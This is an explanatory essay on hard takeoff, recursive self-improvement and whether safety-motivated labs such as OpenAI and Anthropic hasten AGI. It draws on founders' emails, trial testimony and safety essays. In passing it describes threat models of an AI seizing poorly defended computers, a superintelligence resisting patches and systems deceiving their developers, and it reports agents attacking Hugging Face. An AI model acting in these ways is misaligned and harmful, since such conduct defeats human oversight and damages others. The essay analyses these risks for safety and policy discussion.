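# Hard takeoff and the danger of hastening AGI by building it

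## What a hard takeoff is and how a developer could hasten one

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level to far more capable too fast for people to notice what is happening, understand it and correct it. Writers also call it a fast takeoff or FOOM, after the sound effect. It starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, and ends at superintelligence, which far exceeds the best people in almost every domain. "Takeoff" on its own refers to this transition at any speed. A soft takeoff takes years or decades, which leaves people time to respond along the way.

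The speed of takeoff has become a practical matter because some companies that fear a hard takeoff are also building the systems that could cause one. Their work may hasten it while they try to make it safer.

### Where the idea comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended.

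According to a piece in Gizmodo, later writers almost always leave out two of Good's other claims. His paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The two claims conflict if building the machine early leaves less time to work out how to control it.

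Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the idea its modern form in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits him with popularising the essay's central term, recursive self-improvement, which means AI systems building better AI systems, which then build better ones again. Yudkowsky explained it by comparing two bond investors. One holds a fixed sum in bonds and spends the interest, so his earnings grow in proportion to time, y = mt, while the other buys more bonds with the interest, so he earns at a rate that depends on what he already has, dy/dt = my, and his wealth compounds, y = e^(mt). When people do the research, the intelligence behind it stays roughly constant, but once the AI does the research, each gain can speed up the next.

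The equation alone does not determine the speed of growth because m can take any value, as one reader objected in a comment on the essay. If capability doubles every month, it rises about 4,000-fold in a year. If it doubles every five years, the same rise takes sixty years. Growth is exponential in both cases, but only the monthly doubling would look like a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky's argument was qualitative, and he did not believe that anyone could calculate the trajectory. He held that a process feeding on itself should either peter out, because improvements stop yielding further improvements, or run away. It would stay at a pace that suits people only if diminishing returns were exactly right, a narrow gap he called the soft takeoff "keyhole". Whether AI research behaves this way is still disputed, and Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, takes the sceptic's side.

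Yudkowsky described several sources of a sudden jump besides recursion. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a great many. Its methods are the same as before, but it may have passed a threshold, much as a pile of uranium can go critical when someone adds more uranium. He also described forms of overhang, a stock of unused computing power, money or ideas that someone could apply suddenly. And he expected a jump once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject. A commenter argued that if the runaway phase has to wait for an AI that can rewrite a textbook, people might get years or decades of warning, even if the takeoff itself is abrupt.

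"Intelligence explosion" and "hard takeoff" mean different things. An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by recursive self-improvement. It could produce a hard takeoff, but an explosion that took several years might leave time to respond. A sudden, large increase in computing power could also produce a hard takeoff with little recursive self-improvement.

### Putting numbers on the speed

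In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, classified takeoffs by their duration. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) lists his categories as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. Bostrom expressed the rate of change in intelligence as optimization power (the effort going into making the system smarter) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Beyond a point he called crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so optimization power grows with the system's intelligence. Growth then accelerates if recalcitrance stays flat, but its rate stays constant if recalcitrance rises in step with the effort.

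A takeoff can be hard, meaning too fast for correction, without being "fast" on Bostrom's scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, considers years of advances compressed into months or less. A takeoff lasting several months is moderate on Bostrom's scale, but it would still end before a legislature that needs two years to pass a law could respond.

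In "Takeoff speeds" (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a test based on world economic output, which outsiders could check. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. At growth of 3 per cent a year, output takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year.

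AI Impacts looked for past growth faster than this, generalising the test to any doubling of output in n years without an earlier doubling in 4n. They found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand. It probably made a similar jump between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Estimates of output that far back are sparse, as AI Impacts concede for the earlier case, so the finding shows at most that such a jump would be rare but not unprecedented.

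Output can also be a late signal. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI may develop gradually and barely affect total output until it is close to transforming it. Suppose AI accounts for a thousandth of world output and quadruples every year while the rest stands still. After four years, the total is only about a quarter higher. The first one-year doubling begins midway through the fifth year, before any four-year doubling has been completed, so the takeoff counts as fast even though the AI industry has grown at a steady rate throughout. A further problem with the test for safety is that people could lose the ability to correct AI systems before output changes much.

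Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, measures takeoff by tasks instead. He counts takeoff as starting when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ending when it could automate all of them. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, he gave about a 25 per cent chance that this takes less than a year. The chance fell to about 10 per cent when he counted only the tasks of AI research and development. He expected AI to automate AI research before it automated the wider economy, so the automation of research would already be well advanced when AI could do 20 per cent of all cognitive tasks, and the rest would take less time. These are one person's estimates, and some years old, but they show that two people who speak of a one-year takeoff may mean different events.

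### Timeline and takeoff

The timeline is the time from now until AGI arrives. The takeoff begins where the timeline ends, and either can be short while the other is long. (Many writers use the plural more loosely: for Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), "timelines" cover the wait for any of several milestones.) Counting from January 2027, two invented cases look like this:

| | AGI arrives | Superintelligence arrives | Timeline | Takeoff |
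|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and soft | January 2029 | January 2044 | 2 years | 15 years |
| Late and hard | January 2047 | March 2047 | 20 years | 2 months |

If AGI arrives in 2029, people have hardly any time to prepare, but they then have fifteen years to study human-level systems and learn from what goes wrong. Arrival in 2047 gives them two decades to prepare using weaker systems, but they then find out within two months whether those preparations work.

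The usual vocabulary leads people to confuse the two intervals. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that readers hear "slow" and infer that AGI is far away. Christiano used the term for a gradual view, in which AI weaker than AGI would transform the world before AGI came, so large effects would arrive sooner than on the fast view. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 Christiano was predicting very rapid progress very soon, with a takeover by AI systems possible within six to twelve months, and calling for a pause.

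The two intervals are distinct but related. Someone who expects AI to greatly speed up AI research should expect some of that speed-up before AGI, when the automation is partial, and therefore both a shorter timeline and a shorter takeoff.

### Why speed matters to safety

Developers do not get complex systems right the first time, so they rely on finding and correcting errors. With AI, they must do this before the system becomes too capable for people to oversee. Someone has to notice that a model behaves badly, a team has to find the cause and then devise and test a repair, and everyone running the model has to adopt it. If this cycle takes six months, a six-year takeoff allows twelve cycles, each on a somewhat more capable system than the last. A six-week takeoff would be over before developers finished one cycle, so the safeguards in place at the start would have to work on a system unlike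 any that people have tested.

Scott Alexander describes the same contrast in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In a slow takeoff, people can test AIs slightly below human level, bring in governments, and get some things wrong at first, whereas a fast one comes with little warning. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues against Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff, but accepts that if a takeoff lasted days or hours, existing institutions would have effectively no time to impede or check the system.

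The speed of a takeoff also affects how much a developer's lead over its nearest rival matters. A three-month lead matters little if the takeoff lasts fifteen years, but if it lasts two months, a developer with that lead reaches superintelligence before its rival reaches AGI, and nobody can check its mistakes or intentions. The GovAI paper lists a severe erosion of checks on power, within and between states and companies, among the risks of an intelligence explosion, alongside loss of human control.

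A soft takeoff could still be dangerous. Alexander expects it to be muddled, with an outcome that depends on competition among many governments and firms and that no one could steer from a single point. People would have chances to correct errors but might waste them.

### Hastening, and the dilemma of the safety-motivated laboratory

Hastening means making AGI arrive earlier than it would have without a given developer's work. A developer can do this by doing its own research, producing results that others copy, giving demonstrations that draw money into the field, prompting its rivals to speed up, and using AI to do AI research. Using AI this way could also shorten the takeoff, because the same tools would still be in use after AGI arrived.

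*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes self-improving AI as having gone from philosophical speculation to an active research priority. The few companies that build the most capable systems now report on it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in a filing for its planned share listing that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, quotes the filing in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), along with a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. This evidence is hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic commissioned the study and, as Salvaggio notes, redacted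 the material that METR had found most useful. Ball regards using AI to improve AI as a long-standing practice, and is alarmed only by the prospect of a company letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight.

Anthropic is an example of a safety-motivated laboratory, a developer that gives the danger of AGI as a main reason for building it. Such a laboratory faces a choice with a cost on either side. If it builds at the frontier, it can study dangerous systems directly and may keep a less careful developer from getting there first, but its work can shorten the time that everyone has to prepare. If it stays out, it adds nothing to the pace and leaves the frontier to developers who may worry less. (Some people reject the premise that haste is a cost and argue that moving faster now would make the takeoff gentler.)

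Whether it is better for a developer to build or abstain depends on three things. The first is whether a hard takeoff is likely, because time lost before AGI matters most if there will be little time after it. The second is how much a single developer changes the date. If rivals would reach the same point a few weeks later, abstaining would delay AGI by only those few weeks. The third is whether developers will slow down when it matters, since a laboratory that hastens AGI to gain a lead must at some point be willing to use that lead to work on safety.

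## OpenAI's founders and the fear of a hard takeoff, 2015 to 2018

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that might attract many of the field's fifty or so best researchers. Musk replied that it was "Probably worth a conversation". That December they announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory, with Ilya Sutskever, a leading AI researcher, and Greg Brockman, an engineer. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these messages and many later ones between the founders.

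Altman's argument rests on the claims that AI will arrive whatever any one group does and that Google would be a bad first builder. Google already owned DeepMind, a London laboratory that was trying to build AGI. Neither claim concerns timing. Altman did not mention the risk that, even if AGI was inevitable, a new group could make it arrive earlier by giving the best researchers more money and a rival to beat.

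He did think about safety, but mostly in terms of who would hold power. In June he proposed to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", in a "distributed version of the future" that seemed safest to him. In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. So even before OpenAI launched, its founders expected to withhold some work.

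Musk later sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its non-profit mission, and the case reached a federal jury in spring 2026. Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI and that "There was no counterbalance", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. According to Fortune (2026), he traced OpenAI's origin to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist". Altman testified that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Both men were opponents in a lawsuit, recalling events from a decade earlier, but their accounts fit the emails of 2015, in which the main fear is that the wrong people will control AGI. None of those emails discusses how fast a takeoff might be.

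The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict does not settle whether founding OpenAI made the world safer. The judge had warned the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported.

### Alexander's argument against sharing

Six days after OpenAI's launch, Scott Alexander raised an objection based on takeoff speed in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on Slate Star Codex. He criticized an interview in which Altman promised that "any of the work that we do will be available to everyone". Altman reasoned that if many people had AIs, those AIs could contain a bad actor's AI, much as a mostly decent population contains its criminals. Alexander thought this took for granted that people would be able to control a superintelligence at all.

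Alexander assumed that safe AI takes longer to build than unsafe AI. In his example, Dr. Good tests his system until he is confident in it, while Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. If the two are otherwise equal, Dr. Amoral wins because he skips the testing. Dr. Good therefore needs a head start, and Alexander had hoped Dr. Good would get one because the best researchers would understand the danger and join him.

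Publishing everything removes a careful developer's head start. Dr. Good may discover the principles of AI and spend years on tests before using them, but Dr. Amoral can download the same principles and build an AI at once. The least careful developer with enough computing power therefore determines when superintelligence arrives, however careful most of the others are.

Alexander's next premise was a hard takeoff. He pictured an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and begun building a ring around the sun. His main evidence was evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. He also pointed out that the width of the birth canal limits human brains but not computers, so once researchers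 have the basic principles, they might reach superintelligence largely by simulating more neurons. The evolutionary evidence is weaker than it looks, because much of the progress from spears to nuclear weapons came from knowledge that people accumulated over generations, and an AI would not necessarily acquire the equivalent in a month.

Finally, he assumed that developers could not repair a superintelligence once they had built it. When Google Maps sends drivers towards a cliff, Google patches it. A system more capable than its makers might resist the patch, and developers would learn little about how it would behave from testing the cow-level version. If these assumptions are right, sharing AI also fails to spread power, because hardly any time passes between the first useful AI and the point when nobody controls the AIs.

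### The exchange of 2 January 2016

Two weeks later Musk received an email criticising his interviews in praise of open-source AI. The sender's name is blacked out in the email archives, but Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces the message from the trial documents and identifies the sender as Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and head of DeepMind. Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing was no "panacea" for the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Alexander's essay for the more obvious reasons and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Hassabis was not a neutral party, though his motives do not affect whether the argument he cited is sound. Three weeks earlier Altman had heard that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits.

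Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He accurately summarised Alexander's argument that if takeoff is hard and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to create a dangerous system. Without disputing it, he proposed that OpenAI "start being less open" as AGI approached. He took the laboratory's name as a promise to share the benefits of finished AI with everyone, and thought it "totally OK to not share the science", although he considered sharing the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

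The exchange shows that, within a month of the launch, OpenAI's founders were planning around a possible hard takeoff. It does not show how likely they thought one was, because Sutskever's summary is conditional throughout. The plan was not entirely private. When a fact-checker for *Wired* asked in March whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted a reply saying that doing so was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the draft, which did not mention recruitment.

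Under Sutskever's plan, OpenAI would have to recognise that AGI was near before it stopped publishing, and on Alexander's timetable it would have a few weeks' notice at most. By then its rivals would have everything it had already published. The reply also dealt only with publication, which is just one of the ways a laboratory can hasten AGI.

### What follows if a premise is false

If takeoff is soft but safe AI is still harder to build than unsafe AI, Dr. Amoral finishes each stage first, but his system is only a little ahead of everyone else's, and other people have years to notice its faults and respond. Alexander granted that OpenAI's approach makes most sense in a gradual takeoff, in which many developers would have roughly equal AIs that they could adjust as they went, and the main worry would be who controlled them. Sharing would still let a developer that skipped its tests gain ground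 at every stage, but its mistakes would be easier to correct.

Suppose instead that takeoff is hard, but safe AI takes no longer to build. Dr. Amoral has no reason to skip the safety work, since he too would prefer a system that does what he wants. Accidents become less likely, so malice becomes the main danger. Alexander concluded that in this case people would have to worry about a "Dr. Evil" after all, and should not give him their research. The founders' fear of a single controller is also most serious in this case. At the trial, the AI researcher Stuart Russell testified that the first company to develop AGI would have a growing lead over everyone else, according to ABC News. Secrecy could therefore help create the monopoly that OpenAI wanted to prevent. Openness would prevent it only if many developers entered the takeoff nearly level, and those with the most computers would be ahead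 even if everyone had the same code.

If takeoff is soft and safe AI is no harder to build, sharing does little harm, though Alexander doubted that it would achieve much. He noted that Microsoft once seemed certain to dominate computing, and competitors overtook it. Governments can also break up or regulate a company that becomes too powerful, if they have time to see it happening. Whether or not safe AI was harder to build, he opposed sharing in a hard takeoff and could tolerate it in a soft one, so his case against openness depends more on the speed of takeoff than on the difficulty of making AI safe.

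Sutskever's summary contains a further condition, the "overwhelming amount of hardware". Replying to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) tied takeoff speed to how much computing power the first human-level AI would need, and he wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects. If AGI needs enormous computing power, publishing the code does not let a lone fanatic build it, but it does help the few organisations that can afford the machines, which are the competitors most likely to race. That August, Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that people who worked on AI safety disagreed about openness.

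### Bostrom on speed and competition

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), separated two effects that Alexander had treated together. Openness might make AGI arrive sooner, and it might bring the competitors closer to one another. (All three founders of DeepMind are among the people he thanked for comments.)

In the short run, Bostrom expected openness to spread existing techniques faster, because software costs almost nothing to copy. The effect would be small and probably good for the economy, since most AI research was already public. In the longer run, when new research matters too, the effect on the speed of progress is harder to predict. Firms that cannot keep their ideas to themselves have less reason to fund research, but researchers who can read one another's work duplicate less of it. A law or norm that forced everyone to be open could therefore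 speed progress or slow it. Bostrom thought that one laboratory choosing to be more open, as OpenAI had, would probably speed it.

Faster progress leaves less time to prepare. More openness could also put safety research further behind other AI work, because safety research is likely to be fairly open anyway and so would gain less. But Bostrom considered this a comparatively weak reason for secrecy, since a little more openness would change the speed of AI development only modestly. He also gave reasons to want AI sooner. Almost 1 per cent of the population dies each year, and superintelligence might save many of those people or prevent some other catastrophe.

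Bostrom was more worried about competition. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and the leader's advantage shrinks. He supposed that making an otherwise finished AI controllable takes six more months. A developer with a nine-month lead can do that work and still be three months ahead. If openness has cut its lead to two months, a rival catches up four months before the work is done. The leader has the same difficulty if its system runs a hundred times slower when made safe, because it can accept that handicap only while nobody is close behind.

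The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. For example, if each rival independently had a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 19 per cent with two rivals and 65 per cent with ten. So a policy that adds competitors could make the arrival of AGI much more dangerous even if it barely changes the date.

Openness also has benefits. Outsiders can find dangers that a laboratory has missed, and Bostrom thought developers could more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its capabilities, which they can measure. He favoured sharing safety techniques in nearly all circumstances. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. But he doubted Altman's idea that many AIs would restrain one another, partly because AIs built from the same published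 code might all have the same flaw.

He also considered the approach Sutskever had described privately, which was to start open and close later. This might give a laboratory the early benefits of openness without the later costs. But it could not reassure anyone who feared a monopoly, because a laboratory that could end its openness might not share advanced AI. OpenAI had originally offered openness as its answer to the concentration of power, and its plan for a hard takeoff weakened that answer.

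### From sharing to leading

A laboratory can intensify the race without publishing anything. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that however dangerous DeepMind would have been alone, a credible close competitor makes it more dangerous. It adds that sharing results could create additional competitors that are less committed to safety.

In a February 2016 email to fellow OpenAI founders, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won. He wanted a "high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. Sutskever replied more calmly that nobody could yet build AI because the field lacked key ideas.

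By July 2017 Sutskever was arguing that OpenAI should lead in computing power. In an email that OpenAI (2024) released to rebut Musk's lawsuit, he listed what it needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI". It had to have the best results in the field every year, expand its cluster from 600 graphics processors (the chips that train AI systems) to 5,000, and secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought that with enough funding OpenAI had a real chance of setting the conditions under which AGI would be created.

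His forecast resembled a hardware overhang. He expected chips for AI to become ten times faster each year for four or five years. In as little as four years, he thought, an overnight experiment might use so much computing power that researchers with the right algorithm would have "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He expected them to find that algorithm after two to four more years of experiments. If the hardware was already powerful enough and only one idea was missing, publishing that idea would be dangerous, and so would letting a less careful laboratory find it first. But buying the hardware was also a way to hasten AGI. Secrecy might not have protected a lead for long. That month Musk sent his colleagues an article on China's AI plans and warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop".

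OpenAI could not raise billions of dollars as a charity, and its founders fell out over who would control a company that could. Musk left in February 2018. At the trial, Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who had attended a staff meeting with Musk that month, gave new testimony about the departure. According to The American Bazaar (2026), Achiam said that Musk wanted to pursue AGI aggressively because he feared another company would build it first and might misuse it. Achiam told him that this was reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Local News Matters reports that several members of the safety staff also asked what would happen if Musk started a race.

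This account is one man's memory, eight years later, of an argument with Musk, his employer's opponent in court. If it is accurate, Musk was reasoning much as Altman had in 2015, except that Musk now wanted to build AGI outside OpenAI. Meanwhile, OpenAI's staff had pointed out the downside that Altman's first email did not mention.

### The Charter's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). In it, OpenAI expressed concern that late-stage AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

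OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help the leader addresses the problem that Bostrom had described. For example, a careful laboratory might be two months ahead of OpenAI and a year ahead of everyone else, with six months of safety work to do. It would lose first place if it finished that work while OpenAI was still competing, but if OpenAI stopped and helped, it would have a year to do the work.

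The promise does not apply if a careless developer is ahead, nor does it require OpenAI to slow down if it is ahead itself. It also leaves OpenAI to judge which rivals are value-aligned. DeepMind was already doing some safety research in these years, yet Musk had thought its victory would be a disaster. If two laboratories each trust only themselves, both will keep competing.

The trigger also requires someone to estimate that another project has a better than even chance of success, probably without seeing its unpublished work. If progress toward AGI were gradual, two years would be ample time to negotiate. But if success depended on a single missing algorithm, as Sutskever had suggested, the estimate might stay low until somebody found it.

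Two other passages in the Charter turned earlier decisions into policy. OpenAI said that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, later made the same claim about its own work. OpenAI also said that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing. This had been Sutskever's plan in January 2016, but the Charter left out his remark about recruitment.

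The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds. He does not say what would trigger such a period, and he does not repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing.

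## The case for building at the frontier to make it safer

The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI to build a company that put safety more clearly first, but kept OpenAI's view that people worried about AI must work at the cutting edge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that not building AI would deny people its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast would be "reckless". Anthropic therefore looked for a "middle way" of building carefully while succeeding commercially.

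In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the probability of an AI disaster is not fixed but depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems. A careful company could therefore lower the total risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". He is comparing the present with a world that has other AI companies but no Anthropic, and he does not consider a world without AGI as an option.

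The argument rests on four claims. Other people will build AGI whether or not a careful company does. Safety researchers need access to the strongest models. A careful company near the front can change how its rivals and governments behave. If it is ahead, it can also use its lead time for safety work when the systems become dangerous.

### Someone will build it anyway

Altman told Musk in 2015 that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. Amodei makes a similar argument but gives more weight to governments. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed developers could make AI safe.

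Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, made the argument from outside Anthropic in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), though he disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He accepted that the world would be better if almost nobody worked on advancing AI than if many people did. But he thought that world was "off the table", because most people advancing AI do not believe in existential risk or do not care about it, and would continue even if cautious people stopped. By July 2025 he had joined Anthropic, and he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that if the company dropped out, its rivals would think "Now we have a better chance of winning" and would find recruiting easier.

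One objection is that people who say others will build AGI anyway help to make that true. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and in 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI and started a third company. Each new company brought more money into the field and gave the others another competitor. If five laboratories each carry on because the other four would, each can correctly say that withdrawing alone would change little, even though all five withdrawing would change a great deal.

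Karnofsky replies that the others do not reason this way, so no agreement is possible. That is plausible for many employees and investors. It is less convincing for the heads of leading laboratories, several of whom have said publicly that they fear what they are building. They may still be unable to trust one another enough to stop, but outside inspection or a law might reduce that mistrust.

The claim that someone will build AGI anyway also leaves out timing, as Altman's version of it did in 2015. To justify joining the effort to build AGI, a careful company has to show that it would hardly make AGI arrive sooner. Karnofsky thought a careful laboratory could keep its effect on the pace small "simply by not releasing anything that's more advanced than what other labs have released".

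Anthropic once did something similar when it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It began to deploy Claude once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed, and it said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable. By November 2026, however, Amodei was crediting his staff with building "the most capable AI systems", in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A company that releases the most capable systems can no longer use Karnofsky's reason for thinking that it adds little to the pace of AI development.

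### What researchers can learn only from the strongest models

Anthropic called the need for safety research on frontier models "a major reason" that it exists. It argued that the most serious problems, such as a system that deceives its developers, might arise only when AI is near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. These methods include Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself by checking its answers against written principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges. Anthropic added that researchers need to see whether a method that works on one generation of models still works on the next.

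The remaining argument for building at the frontier applies even if safety research fails. Anthropic did not claim to know whether making advanced AI safe would be easy, hard or impossible. If it is impossible, the company said, its job would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. It expected that only large models could provide evidence strong enough to persuade them. This argument assumes that someone would heed the warning.

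Anthropic admitted that this put it in a difficult position. It said it must avoid "a scenario in which safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". But it also thought that vital work would go much more slowly if the most careful researchers only worked with systems far behind the frontier.

But much safety research can be done without frontier models, and some of the best examples are Anthropic's own. Its researchers had made progress in working out what computations neural networks perform (mechanistic interpretability) by studying small language models. They found a mechanism that seemed to account for much of these models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Anthropic also planned to train harmful tendencies such as deception into small models, because doing this to highly capable ones would be dangerous.

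Amodei's later comments make the 2023 case look weaker. He said he had seen little point in a pause that year because studying the alignment risks of the models then available was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls current models a "gold mine". If he is right, researchers learned rather little about the most serious risks from frontier access in the year Anthropic published its case for it, while any effect on the pace of AI had already begun. His defenders could reply that a company needs staff, chips and revenue before it can work at the frontier, so it cannot wait until the models become informative to start building them up. Anthropic made a related point in 2023, when it said that an organisation needs practice at putting new safety research into working systems quickly.

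Researchers can also study a frontier model without building one. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. If this works, they can examine the strongest systems without adding a competitor to the race. But they need the company's consent, and if they find a flaw in how it trains its models, they cannot change the training. Outside evaluators can do much of the testing that a safety-motivated laboratory would do, but less of the work on new training methods.

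A hard takeoff makes frontier safety research less valuable. If the worst problems appear only near human level, researchers can't start working on them until such systems exist, and a two-month takeoff would leave them two months. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem when it wrote that using AI for AI research could make the transition "especially swift", and that the most dangerous scenarios might look like the safest ones until very powerful AI existed. Frontier safety research is most valuable if takeoff is soft, or if models somewhat below human level already have the faults that matter above it.

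Successful safety research can also do harm. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. In an invented example, a developer would earn $10 billion from a release, while an accident would cost it $50 billion and cost everyone else $1 trillion. At a 30 per cent chance of an accident, the developer's expected accident cost is $15 billion, which is more than it would earn, so it doesn't release the system. Safety researchers then reduce the chance to 10 per cent. The developer's expected cost falls to $5 billion, so it releases the system, and everyone else now faces an expected loss of $100 billion. Better safety techniques do not help here unless something also makes developers take account of harm to other people.

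### The race to the top

Amodei's answer to that problem is what he calls the race to the top. He wants to prove that a company can follow responsible practices, and to use market pressure to spread them. Anthropic can publish safety techniques for other companies to adopt. Good practices can attract staff, which pushes competitors to match them. Detailed public analyses of risk can help outsiders oversee the industry. Amodei denies that the strategy means "rushing to build safe AI" before anyone else builds the unsafe kind.

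Amodei illustrates this with recruiting. Many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. When they accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in X after a few candidates have said so. This is believable because every laboratory wants the same small number of researchers, who can choose among employers. But he names neither the practice nor the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise X to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression of how much X matters.

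Anthropic, for example, committed itself to embedded evaluators in September 2026 without waiting for anyone else. In his November essay, Amodei pointed out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between the American government and leading AI companies, had since advocated similar steps for the industry. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI then announced it would allow "at least some form of embedded evaluators". The order of events fits Amodei's account, but Anthropic's example was not the only influence. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which gave both OpenAI and the government their own reason to want inspectors.

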